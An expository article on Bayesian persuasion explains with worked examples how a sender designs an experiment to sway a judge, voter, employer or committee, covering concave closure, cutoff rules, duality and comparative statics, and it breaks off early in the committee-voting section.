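# Bayesian persuasion: how an interested outsider designs a public experiment to sway a decision-maker or a committee

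## The problem: changing a decision by choosing what gets tested

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of game theory about influence through evidence. One party, the sender, wants another, the receiver, to make a particular decision. He cannot pay her or give her orders, but he can choose the experiment, including which facts to investigate, by what method, and with what chances of error. The receiver sees which experiment he chose and its result, revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and then does whatever she thinks best. A drug company designing a trial for a regulator is in roughly this position, and so is a lobbyist commissioning a study for a politician. The sender can often gain from choosing the experiment even though the receiver knows what he wants and knows that he chose it with that in mind.

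*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper that gave the field its name, begins with a prosecutor and a judge. Before any investigation, both put the probability that the defendant is guilty at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

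If he investigates nothing, the judge stays at 0.3 and always acquits. If he orders a perfect investigation, she convicts exactly the guilty, 30 percent of defendants. One might expect that to be his ceiling, since only 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the judge is rational. His best investigation in fact yields twice as many convictions. It has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". A guilty defendant always draws the result "guilty". An innocent one draws "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. For 100 defendants the numbers come out like this:

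| Result | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Total | Probability of guilt given the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "guilty" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| "innocent" | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the first row: (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A 0.5 probability of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

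Half of the people the judge convicts are guilty, so she could not do better by acquitting them. Over the 100 cases she reaches the right verdict 70 times (30 guilty people convicted, 40 innocent people acquitted), the same number as if she ignored the investigation and acquitted everybody. Only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence. He has little room to produce more false "guilty" results, though. If half of innocent defendants received one, the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt after that result would fall to about 0.46 and she would convict nobody.

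At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. This assumption matters little. A prosecutor who doesn't want to rely on it can lower the innocent defendant's chance of a "guilty" result from 3/7 (about 0.429) to 0.42. The judge then slightly favours conviction, and the prosecutor loses less than one conviction per hundred defendants.

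### Terms and order of play

The state is the unknown fact that matters to the decision, here guilt or innocence. The prior is the probability someone assigns to a state before the experiment, and the posterior is the probability they assign after seeing the result. An experiment, which many papers call a signal, is a rule that sets the probability of each possible result in each state. Two numbers fully describe the prosecutor's investigation, the probability of a "guilty" result when the defendant is guilty (1) and when the defendant is innocent (3/7).

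As the statistician David Blackwell defined it, one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first one's results can produce the second. A perfect test is more informative than the prosecutor's investigation, because changing each "innocent" result to "guilty" with probability 3/7 turns the first into the second. Not every pair of experiments can be ranked this way. For example, a test that never incriminates an innocent defendant but catches only half of the guilty can prove guilt but not innocence. The prosecutor's investigation can prove innocence but not guilt, so adding noise to either one cannot produce the other.

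The game runs in this order:

1. The sender publicly chooses an experiment, without knowing the state.
2. The experiment produces a result, with the probabilities that the sender's design assigns to the true state.
3. The receiver, who knows the design, sees the result and works out her posterior.
4. She takes the action that is best for her at that posterior, and both sides receive their payoffs.

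It makes no difference whether the state is drawn at random before or after step 1, because the sender does not see it when he chooses the experiment.

### What an experiment can do to beliefs

No investigation the prosecutor designs can make the judge more convinced of guilt on average. The probability of a result times the probability of guilt given that result is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the result occurs. Added up over all the results, these products equal the prior probability of guilt. In the example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An honest experiment that sometimes raises the judge's belief must therefore sometimes lower it, by enough to keep the average at the prior. A distribution of beliefs whose average equals the prior is called Bayes-plausible.

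The converse also holds, and the theory relies heavily on it. For any Bayes-plausible spread, there is an experiment that produces it, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show how to construct one. The probability of a result in a given state should equal the intended posterior probability of that state after the result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. The "guilty" result should leave the judge with a 0.5 probability of guilt and occur 60 percent of the time. Its probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones, as in the investigation above.

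An experiment can produce any spread of beliefs that averages 0.3, the judge's initial probability of guilt. Suppose someone wants her to end at either 0.1 or 0.7. The average is 0.3 only if she ends at 0.1 two thirds of the time and at 0.7 one third of the time. An experiment achieves this if it gives an incriminating result for 7/9 of guilty defendants and 1/7 of innocent ones. This spread is feasible, but it is a poor plan for the prosecutor because the judge convicts in only a third of cases.

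The prosecutor can gain even though he can't change the judge's average belief, because her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches 0.5. Raising it above 0.5 doesn't help him further, and lowering it below 0.3 doesn't hurt him, since she would already acquit at 0.3. If she instead set a sentence in proportion to her belief, and he cared only about its average length, every experiment would give him the same expected result.

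### What the model assumes

The sender and receiver start from the same prior, so the sender can compute exactly what the receiver will believe after each result. This lets the prosecutor design an investigation in which one result moves the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5.

In the model, information is free and the sender can choose any experiment. The second assumption seems unrealistic, because real laboratories cannot settle every question. Kamenica and Gentzkow answer that one can define the state as the outcome of the most informative test available. The sender then chooses how much the experiment reveals about that outcome. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of "full disclosure". The judge learns everything the best test can show, which may not establish whether the defendant did it.

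The sender knows no more than the receiver when he chooses the experiment. If the prosecutor had already seen a confession or privately learned of an alibi, the judge would have to consider what his choice of a soft or hard investigation implied about the defendant's guilt. Because he has no such private information, she learns nothing about guilt from his choice.

The last requirement is commitment, which means that the sender runs the experiment he announced and its result is truthfully reported. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) separate commitment into two promises, to remain only partly informed and to disclose everything learned. In the published article, they show that the second promise can be weakened without changing the outcomes. The sender may withhold some or all of his findings, so long as the receiver knows which experiment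 he ran and can verify whatever he reports. A prosecutor would gain nothing by withholding an "innocent" report, because the judge would infer that result from his silence. A legal duty or a public register of trials can make a sender keep his promises. But in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) find conditions under which a sender who can privately run extra experiments and choose which results to report can no longer get the full commitment payoff.

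### Cheap talk and disclosure

Most older theories of strategic communication begin with a sender who already knows the state. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk, in which the sender can make any claim without penalty and nobody can check it. A prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone.

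In a disclosure game, the prosecutor holds hard evidence. His message must contain the truth but may leave out part of it (Titova and Zhang 2025, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*). He would prove guilt whenever he could, the judge would treat silence as a sign of innocence, and 30 percent of defendants would be convicted.

The judge therefore convicts no one under cheap talk, 30 percent of defendants under disclosure, and 60 percent when the prosecutor commits to a test in advance. The extra 30 percentage points are all innocent defendants. The test must incriminate some innocent defendants and clear others at random, with fixed odds, and a prosecutor who already knew that a defendant was innocent would never willingly risk a result that cleared the defendant. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other communication game between the two would give the prosecutor more than commitment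 does.

Commitment can benefit the sender even when the receiver ends up with the same beliefs as without it. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges 2019) gives an example with four possible actions in which a cheap-talk sender, who is free to lie, and a sender committed to a reliable test lead the receiver to the same two posteriors with the same probabilities. The expected payoff is 2 for the cheap-talk sender and 2.8 for the committed sender. The cheap-talk sender will mix his messages in the required way only if they all give him the same expected payoff, and to keep these payoffs equal the receiver must sometimes respond to the better message with an action the sender dislikes. The payoffs don't have to be equal for the committed sender, because he can't deviate from the test.

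### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is decades older than the courtroom example. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied arms control negotiations under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither side could be sure what an agreement was worth to it, because neither knew the other's arsenal. The reports were hard to obtain until they were published in 1995 as Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

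In Aumann and Maschler's simplest model, two players play the same game repeatedly, and only one of them knows which game it is. Whenever the informed player acts on his knowledge, he reveals some of it. Aumann and Maschler showed that by randomising his early moves, with odds that depend on what he knows, he can produce any distribution of beliefs in his opponent that averages to the prior. Game theorists call this result the splitting lemma, and it also lets the prosecutor choose the posteriors.

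Researchers dispute how close persuasion is to Aumann and Maschler's repeated game. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the two problems mathematically analogous, because the equilibrium that Aumann and Maschler use implicitly allows for commitment. Forges disagrees. The informed player in the repeated game knows the state and cannot commit himself, and most of the work there is showing that his opponent can stop him from getting more than the splitting lemma gives him. Persuasion has no equivalent of that result, because the receiver is not trying to limit the sender's payoff. Forges seems right that persuasion borrows from the first step of the older theory.

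The direct forerunner in economics is *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007). It models a leader who can gather evidence for free but has no private information, because everyone sees each piece as it arrives. His only power is to decide when to stop, much as a committee chairman can call the vote while opinion favours him. In the working paper behind the article, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), Brocas and Carrillo stress that the other side cannot hold the stopping against him as evidence, because he knows no more than they do. If he withheld a finding, he would reveal that he had something to hide.

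They also calculate how often the leader succeeds. If belief starts at p and he stops when it rises to H or falls to L, it reaches H first with probability (p − L)/(H − L). Suppose the prosecutor releases evidence in small pieces and stops when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5 or when innocence is all but certain. The judge's belief starts at 0.3, so it reaches 0.5 with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. If the defendant is innocent, their companion formula gives a probability of 3/7. A leader who can only choose when to stop therefore does exactly as well as a prosecutor who designs the whole investigation in advance.

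Brocas and Carrillo studied a model with two states and a stream of identical yes-or-no signals. Kamenica and Gentzkow allowed any finite number of states, any preferences on either side and any experiment. They also replaced the search for the best experiment with a much easier search over Bayes-plausible distributions of beliefs.

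## Finding the best experiment for a single decision-maker

With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so anyone can carry out this search on graph paper. The method that Kamenica and Gentzkow developed comes down to five steps:

1. For every belief μ, work out which action the receiver would take.
2. Plot the sender's expected payoff from that action against μ. Call the resulting curve v(μ).
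3. Draw the concave closure V(μ), the lowest concave curve lying on or above v. (A curve is concave if no straight line joining two of its points ever passes above it.) The closure runs straight across any dip or jump in v.
4. Find the prior on the horizontal axis. The height of V there is the most the sender can get. If V is higher than v at that point, the prior sits under a straight stretch of V, and the two ends of that stretch are the beliefs his experiment should produce.
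5. Recover the experiment with the rule given earlier. In symbols it is π(s|ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω), for result s in state ω, where μₛ is the belief after that result, τ its overall probability and μ₀ the prior.

For the judge, v is 0 at beliefs below 0.5, where she acquits, and 1 from 0.5 upward, where she convicts. The lowest concave curve that rises from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5 is a straight line, so the closure is V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5 and V(μ) = 1 after that. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6 and v is 0. The sloped line runs between beliefs of 0 and 0.5, so step 5 gives the same investigation as in the courtroom example.

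The closure gives the right answer because it marks the highest average payoff the sender can reach. Each result of an experiment puts him at some point on v. With two results, his expected payoff is a weighted average of two such points, which lies on the straight line between them, directly above the prior. He can achieve any such average because some experiment produces any Bayes-plausible spread of beliefs. Adding a third or fourth result doesn't get him above the closure.

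The same graph gives the solution for every prior. If the receiver approves at any belief of t or higher and the prior μ₀ is below t, the sender's best experiment gets approval with probability μ₀/t. With the same judge, whose threshold is 0.5, the prosecutor could get convictions in 20 percent of cases if the prior were 0.1 and in 90 percent if it were 0.45.

The graph can have more than one jump. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, gives the example of a school that chooses its grading policy before it knows anything about a student. The student is strong with probability 0.2, and an employer hires anyone who seems at least 0.5 likely to be strong. The employer also interviews the student and gets the right impression with probability q. The graph therefore jumps at two beliefs, 1 − q and q. If the grade leaves the employer at a belief of 1 − q, the employer hires only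 after a good interview, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), whereas at a belief of q the employer hires even after a bad interview.

The closure depends on which of these two points has the steeper line from the origin. The slope is 2q for the inflated grade and 1/q for the grade that convinces the employer outright. Kolotilin interprets the slope as value for money, with the belief as the price of a grade and the prior as the school's budget. If q = 0.6, the slopes are 1.2 and 1.67, so the school should use the grade that convinces the employer outright. A third of students get it, and the employer hires them all. If q = 0.75, the slopes are 1.5 and 1.33, so the school should use the inflated grade. It gives this grade to 80 percent of students, and the employer hires only those who also interview well. They make up 30 percent of all students, compared with about 27 percent hired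 under the stricter policy. The best policy changes at an accuracy of about 0.71, where the two slopes are equal.

### When an experiment helps the sender

The sender gains from an experiment exactly when V is higher than v at the prior. If v is concave everywhere, V equals v and he can do no better than silence. If v is convex everywhere, V is the straight line between the endpoints of v and full disclosure is best. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the judge sets a sentence between 0 and 1 equal to her belief in guilt. Full disclosure gives the prosecutor an expected payoff of 0.3 whether his payoff is the square of the sentence, which is convex, or its square root, which is concave. Silence gives him 0.09 in the first case and about 0.55 in the second.

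Yes-or-no decisions usually give neither shape, and v is hard to draw with more than three states. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore also look for conditions on the two parties' preferences. The first is that there is some information the sender would share. This means that if he privately held some belief, he would rather have the receiver act on it than take her default action, the one she takes at the prior. Without such information, every result would lead to an action he likes no better than the default, so he should stay silent. If such information exists and the receiver prefers her default action by a clear margin, the sender always gains.

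The margin matters because it lets the receiver's belief fall a little without making the sender worse off. For example, a weak test might move the judge's belief either down to 0.29 or up to 0.5. Her belief must average 0.3, so it reaches 0.5 about one time in 21. The prosecutor still gains, because the judge convicts in about 5 percent of cases instead of none.

When the receiver has a finite list of actions, exact indifference at the prior would be a coincidence, so the margin nearly always exists. The gain can still be arbitrarily small when the list is very long and the actions are finely graded.

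### How to recognise the best experiment

Suppose the prosecutor first commissions a test that incriminates 25 of the 30 guilty defendants and 25 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 50 people. The prosecutor can improve the test by making it catch the other five guilty defendants as well. This adds five convictions and raises the judge's belief after a "guilty" result to 30/55, or about 0.545, which is above the 0.5 she needs to convict. The prosecutor can therefore let the test incriminate five more innocent people, which lowers her belief to exactly 0.5. She then convicts 60 people, and he can't improve the test any further.

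Each of the two repairs corresponds to a general property of the best experiment. First, when the receiver takes the sender's least preferred action, she is certain that it is the right one. Otherwise, some of the cases she rejects would be favourable, and the sender could use them to win more approvals. Second, when she approves, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting. If she strictly preferred to approve, he could mix in more unfavourable cases and she would still approve.

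Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the first property for any action that is worst for the sender in every state. The second property, indifference, holds at any belief that leaves every state possible, and at any belief that leads to the best action the sender can hope for. It can fail when the sender is exactly indifferent between two of the actions he induces, but a slight change in his payoffs removes this exception. It can also fail when the receiver has private information. Under the school's stricter policy, for example, an employer who has just held a good interview strictly prefers to hire.

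The best experiment can also be simple. If two results lead the receiver to the same action, the sender can merge them into one, because that action is still best for her when she knows only that one of the two occurred. He can therefore replace the results with recommendations, one per action, and she will follow them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010), in *Bayesian Persuasion Web Appendix*, show that he never needs more results than there are actions or states, whichever number is smaller. For a yes-or-no decision, a test with two results is enough, however many states there are.

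### What the receiver gains

The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts per 100 cases with or without the investigation, and this lack of improvement is not specific to the numbers in that example. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a policy trial to win approval for a proposal. It begins with a single voter who would reject the proposal based on the prior alone. Under the politician's best experiment, this voter gains nothing from seeing the result.

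The experiment leaves the decision-maker's expected payoff unchanged. When the result leads her to reject, she gets the same payoff as she would have without the experiment, because she would have rejected then too. When the result leads her to approve, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so her expected payoff is again the same as from rejecting.

A rational receiver who decides alone can always ignore an experiment, so it cannot lower her expected payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude from this that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people may not be fully rational.

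The result depends on there being only two actions, on the sender wanting approval in every state, and on the receiver having no information of her own. Kolotilin's employer does have information, from interviewing the student. A more accurate interview can leave her worse off, because the school may respond by disclosing less. Suppose her payoff is 1 from hiring a strong student and −1 from hiring a weak one. If the interview's accuracy is 0.7, the school uses the stricter grade and her expected payoff is about 0.11. If the accuracy is 0.72, the school uses the inflated grade and her expected payoff is zero.

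A receiver who gains nothing by deciding for herself may do better to hand the decision to someone harder to convince, as Alonso and Câmara point out. Suppose the judge passes the case to a colleague who convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. Now 90 percent of the people the prosecutor's test incriminates must be guilty. The test still incriminates all 30 guilty defendants but only about three innocent ones. By the first judge's own standard, about 97 verdicts in 100 are correct, compared with 70 when she decides herself.

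She would get the same benefit if she could bind herself to a stricter standard. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver could force the sender to disclose everything if she could commit to the action worst for him whenever she was left in any doubt. Such a promise is hard to keep, because the judge would want to convict a defendant who is 80 percent likely to be guilty. A strict colleague would not be tempted to convict on that evidence, and in a committee a demanding voting rule can serve a similar purpose.

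### More than two states

With three states, v becomes a surface over a triangle of possible beliefs, and with more states no one can picture it. For a yes-or-no decision, the problem is much easier if the sender chooses how often the experiment should lead to approval in each state, instead of choosing beliefs.

Let μ₀(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, and let δ(ω) be the receiver's net payoff from approving in that state, compared with rejecting. Let x(ω) be the probability that the experiment leads to approval when the state is ω. Alonso and Câmara show that the sender's problem is then a linear program, meaning that both the goal and the constraints are simple weighted sums:

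- maximise Σ x(ω) μ₀(ω), the overall probability of approval,
- subject to Σ x(ω) μ₀(ω) δ(ω) ≥ 0, with every x(ω) between 0 and 1.

The constraint requires that approving be worthwhile for the receiver on average across all the cases in which the experiment recommends approval. If it is, she follows the recommendation.

Suppose a proposal is good with probability 0.3, middling with probability 0.2 and bad with probability 0.5. Approval gives the voter +1 if it is good, −1 if it is middling and −2 if it is bad. On the prior, her expected payoff from approval is 0.3 − 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.9, so she rejects. If she learned the state, she would approve only good proposals, 30 percent of the total. The politician's best experiment does considerably better for him:

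| State | Prior | Voter's payoff from approval | Share approved | Contribution to approval | Contribution to voter's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.3 | +1 | all | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Middling | 0.2 | −1 | all | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Bad | 0.5 | −2 | one tenth | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.55 | 0 |

Approving the good proposals gives the voter an expected gain of 0.3, so the politician can also get other proposals approved as long as the voter's expected loss from them is no more than 0.3. The voter loses 1 from a middling proposal and 2 from a bad one, so the politician includes the middling ones first. Together they use up 0.2 of the gain. The remaining 0.1 offsets the loss from bad proposals with a total probability of 0.05, which is a tenth of them. This brings the total probability of approval to 0.55. If the politician had started with the bad proposals, the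 whole gain would have offset only a probability of 0.15, and the total would have been 0.45.

The general proof uses the same swap. If an experiment lets some bad proposals through while stopping some middling ones, the politician can stop one bad proposal and let two middling ones through instead. This raises the probability of approval without changing the voter's expected payoff, so the original experiment cannot be the best one.

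This implies Alonso and Câmara's cutoff rule. The voter approves for sure in every state that is better for her than a cutoff state, rejects for sure in every state that is worse, and may do either at the cutoff. The order in which the politician adds states depends only on how much each one hurts the voter, and the prior determines how far down that order he can go. If good proposals had probability 0.15 and bad ones 0.65, the surplus would cover only three quarters of the middling proposals, and the voter would reject every bad one. The best experiment for a biased sender therefore ranks proposals correctly but sets the bar for approval too low.

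Alonso and Câmara also describe the solution geometrically. The rejection and approval beliefs lie on a line through the prior, and the probability of approval is the same ratio of distances as in Brocas and Carrillo's stopping formula. With three or more states, the politician must also choose the line's direction, and the cutoff rule identifies the best one.

The rule also helps with a problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow leave partly unsolved. A firm lets a consumer try a product before she decides whether to buy it. Her value for it lies between 0 and 1, and she buys if its expected value is at least that of her alternative. Suppose her alternative is worth 0.6 and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Without a trial, she expects 0.5 and doesn't buy. If the trial revealed her exact value, 40 percent of such consumers would buy. Under the cutoff rule, the trial should tell her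 only whether her value is above 0.2. Consumers above 0.2 have an average value of exactly 0.6, so 80 percent of consumers buy. The rest learn only that their value is below 0.2, and they don't buy.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that plotting the firm's payoff against the expected value alone and taking the concave closure shows whether the firm can gain from a trial. The height of the closure, however, is only an upper bound on what the firm can get. Here the bound is 0.5/0.6, or about 83 percent. The firm can't reach it because the trial would have to leave the consumers who don't buy with an expected value of exactly zero, and too few consumers have values that low.

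When the receiver has more than two actions, or the sender's payoff depends on the state, a larger linear program finds the best experiment. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, describe one with a variable for every pair of state and action, giving the probability of recommending that action in that state. The constraints ensure that the receiver does at least as well by following each recommendation as by taking any other action.

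In one example, an investor must choose one of two stocks on a broker's advice. Each stock is equally likely to have a low, moderate or high short-term return, worth 0, slightly more than 1, or 2. In the long run, a moderate stock returns 1 and the other types return nothing. The investor cares about the short run and the broker about the long run. Full disclosure gives the broker an expected payoff of 1/3, because the investor picks the stock with the higher short-term return. Saying nothing also gives 1/3. The broker's best policy is to recommend the moderate stock if there is exactly one and otherwise to pick at random. This yields 5/9, and the investor follows the advice because the recommended stock has a slightly higher expected short-term return.

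The size of these programs can become a problem. With ten stocks of three types each, there are 59,049 states. Dughmi and Xu give an efficient exact method for when the stocks are independent and all have the same odds. If the odds differ between stocks, calculating the sender's best payoff exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. The sender can still get close to that payoff by solving the program on a random sample of states, provided the receiver follows advice that may be very slightly worse for her than some alternative.

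### Checking an answer with prices

Duality gives a way to prove that no other experiment beats a proposed one. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, assign a price to each state. The price of a belief is the average of the state prices, weighted by the probabilities in that belief. The beliefs an experiment produces average out to the prior, so their average price equals the prior's price. If every belief's price is at least the payoff it brings the sender, no experiment can give him an average payoff above the prior's price.

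For the judge, prices of 2 for guilt and 0 for innocence meet the condition. The price of a belief μ is then 2μ, which is at least 1 whenever she convicts. The price of the prior is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The prosecutor's investigation achieves 0.6, so it must be the best one.

Prices of 1.5 for good proposals, 0.5 for middling ones and 0 for bad ones work. The voter approves only if the probability of good, minus the probability of middling, minus twice the probability of bad, is at least zero. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this means that 1.5 times the probability of good plus 0.5 times the probability of middling must be at least 1. So every belief at which she approves costs at least 1. The prior costs 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, which confirms the earlier answer without searching through other experiments.

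The two prices can also be used to calculate how much a more favorable prior would help the politician. Moving 0.01 of prior probability from bad to good would raise the politician's chance of approval by 0.015, which is 0.01 times the difference between the prices.

Dworczak and Kolotilin explain the prices with a manufacturer who holds a stock of raw materials (the prior) and can turn them into various products (beliefs), each with a known income. A wholesaler offers to buy the whole stock at prices high enough that the manufacturer would earn at least as much from selling the materials for any product as from making it. The lowest total offer that meets this condition equals the most the manufacturer could earn from production. Similarly, Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, treat the sender as a consumer who uses the prior to buy posterior beliefs.

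This approach is most useful when the state, such as a student's ability, can take any value in a range. A belief is then a distribution over infinitely many states, and the concave closure is defined on an infinite-dimensional space. Kolotilin instead works with the payoffs in each state and obtains tests that are easy to apply. In his model, full disclosure is best if and only if the sender would rather reveal any two states than pool them. Full disclosure fails a similar test in the prosecutor example, because pooling one guilty and one innocent defendant gets him two convictions, while revealing who is who gets him one. Suitable prices always exist when the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states they may not, but Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that they do if the sender's payoff doesn't change too abruptly with the receiver's belief.

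### Lobbying a politician who can adjust policy by degrees

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their method to a lobbyist who commissions a study for a well-meaning politician. The politician chooses a policy a between 0 and 1, and the state ω is the policy that would be best for society. Her payoff is −(a − ω)², so she does best by setting a equal to her expectation of ω.

The lobbyist's preferred policy is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed target greater than 1 and α lies between 0 and 1. His payoff is minus the squared distance between the actual policy and his preferred one. The two parameters describe different kinds of disagreement. A high α means he wants policy to respond strongly to the facts, while a high ω\* means he wants a higher policy whatever the facts are.

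After substituting the politician's choice into the lobbyist's payoff, most of the terms have the same average under every experiment. What remains is

lobbyist's payoff = constant + (2α − 1) × (expected ω)².

The lobbyist's expected payoff is convex in the decision-maker's expectation if α is above 1/2, so he funds a fully revealing study. If α is below 1/2, his payoff is concave and he funds no study. If α is exactly 1/2, all studies are equally good for him.

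The threshold comes from comparing the lobbyist's losses when the politician learns ω and when she learns nothing. If she learns ω, policy moves one for one with it, while the lobbyist wants it to move by only α, so policy overshoots by 1 − α for each unit that ω departs from its average. If she learns nothing, policy doesn't move and falls short by α per unit. With squared losses, the lobbyist prefers that she learn ω when (1 − α)² is less than α², which means α is greater than 1/2.

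Suppose the best policy is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Full disclosure changes the lobbyist's payoff by (2α − 1) × 0.21, where 0.21 is the variance of ω. If α = 0.8 he gains 0.126, and if α = 0.2 he loses 0.126. A half-revealing study like the prosecutor's, which leaves the politician expecting either 0 or 0.5, changes his payoff by (2α − 1) × 0.06. Such a study is optimal for him only if α is exactly 1/2.

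The target ω\* has no effect on what he discloses. Whether he wants a policy of 1.1 or of 10, no study can change the politician's average policy, which is 0.3 in this example, so his loss from the gap between that average and his target is the same whichever study he chooses. An interest group with extreme demands may therefore disclose everything, as long as it wants policy to respond strongly enough to the facts. This holds even when α is greater than 1 and the group wants policy to overreact.

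Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast these all-or-nothing studies with the common observation that industry-funded research tends to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience for such research may not be fully rational, that the industry may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example. The last explanation can apply in ordinary cases, such as when a politician must either approve or reject a product. The politician is then in the judge's position, and a rational lobbyist would commission a study that leans toward approval.

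### Why closer interests can mean less information

In the lobbying example, a higher α brings the two parties' interests closer together and can lead to more disclosure. The courtroom gives the opposite result. Suppose the judge becomes readier to convict, which brings her closer to a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. For each indifference threshold, his best investigation gives these results per 100 defendants:

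| Judge convicts at a belief of | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Convictions gained by investigating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 45 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 0 |

As the judge's threshold for conviction falls, the prosecutor needs less evidence to win a conviction, so he lets the test incriminate more innocent people. Each test is less informative in Blackwell's sense than the test for a higher threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the judge convicts everyone on the prior alone, so the prosecutor doesn't investigate.

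Kamenica and Gentzkow identify two opposing effects of closer alignment between sender and receiver. The sender has more reason to provide information when the receiver responds to it more nearly as he would like, but he can also get the action he wants with less information. Either effect can be stronger. Closer alignment never makes the sender worse off, though his gain from running an experiment can fall if the receiver starts to favour him by default, as the last row of the table shows.

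The two sides' interests can also move closer if the prosecutor starts to care somewhat about the innocent. Suppose his payoff from convicting an innocent person drops from 1 to 0.5, while his payoff from convicting a guilty one stays at 1. He runs the same investigation as before, since every extra conviction still benefits him. He changes it only when convicting an innocent person becomes worse for him than an acquittal, and then he switches straight to full disclosure.

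Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study which changes in the sender's payoff reliably lead him to provide more information. They focus on problems where his payoff depends only on the expected state, and they compare experiments by how widely they spread that expectation. A more convex payoff curve should make him value information more, and they prove that it never leads him to choose a strictly less informative experiment. If the state has only two possible values, he chooses an experiment at least as informative as before.

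With more values, he may choose a new experiment that cannot be ranked against the old one. Ruling this out for every prior requires any valley between two hills of the original payoff curve to be steep-walled, wide and shallow, like a crater. Curves that are first convex and then concave qualify because they have no valley between hills, but many other curves don't. The reverse guarantee, that a less convex curve leads to less information, holds for every prior only if the original curve was convex throughout or concave throughout.

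Their proof shows how the ranking can fail. Suppose the sender's first experiment reveals only whether the state is above or below some point X. If his payoff curve then becomes more convex at the low end, he may instead reveal the lowest states exactly, up to some point below X, and pool all the higher ones. The receiver learns more about low states, but she can no longer tell a state just below X from one far above it. Whether she prefers the new experiment therefore depends on the decision she has to make.

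## Designing one public experiment for a voting committee

An outsider who wants approval from a legislature, board or jury has to persuade enough members to win the vote. Those members may disagree about how much evidence they need or what would make the proposal good. Alonso and Câmara, whose single-voter case appeared above, built their model mainly to study such groups.

A politician wants a group of n members to replace the status quo with a new proposal. Under a k-voting rule, the proposal passes if at least k members vote for it. For three members, simple majority means k = 2 and unanimity means k = 3. The politician gets a payoff of 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. He designs one experiment, and all the members see its result. They start from the same prior, so they reach the same posterior. They can still vote differently, because the proposal may be worth more to one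 member than to another in the same state.

Each member votes for the proposal if she expects it to be at least as good for her as the status quo. She doesn't need to consider whether her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, because everyone in this model has the same information. If the others had private information, she could infer something about it from a close vote. Alonso and Câmara also exclude equilibria in which members vote against a proposal they like only because no single vote could make it pass.

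The win set is the set of beliefs at which the proposal passes. Under unanimity, it contains only the beliefs at which every member approves. When one vote is enough (k = 1), it contains every belief at which at least one member approves. For values of k in between, it contains every belief at which all members of some coalition of k approve.

A single voter who approves at two beliefs also approves at any mixture of them, but a committee may not. One majority may approve at the first belief and a different majority at the second, while most members vote no at a belief halfway between the two. The politician can exploit such gaps in the win set.

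### Winning with a different majority each time

Alonso and Câmara's first example has three members, three equally likely states and simple majority rule. The status quo is worth 0 to everyone, and the proposal has these payoffs:

| Member | State a | State b | State c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Under the prior, each member expects a payoff of (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from the proposal, so all three vote no. Full disclosure doesn't help the politician, because in every state one member gains and two lose, and the proposal fails by two votes to one.

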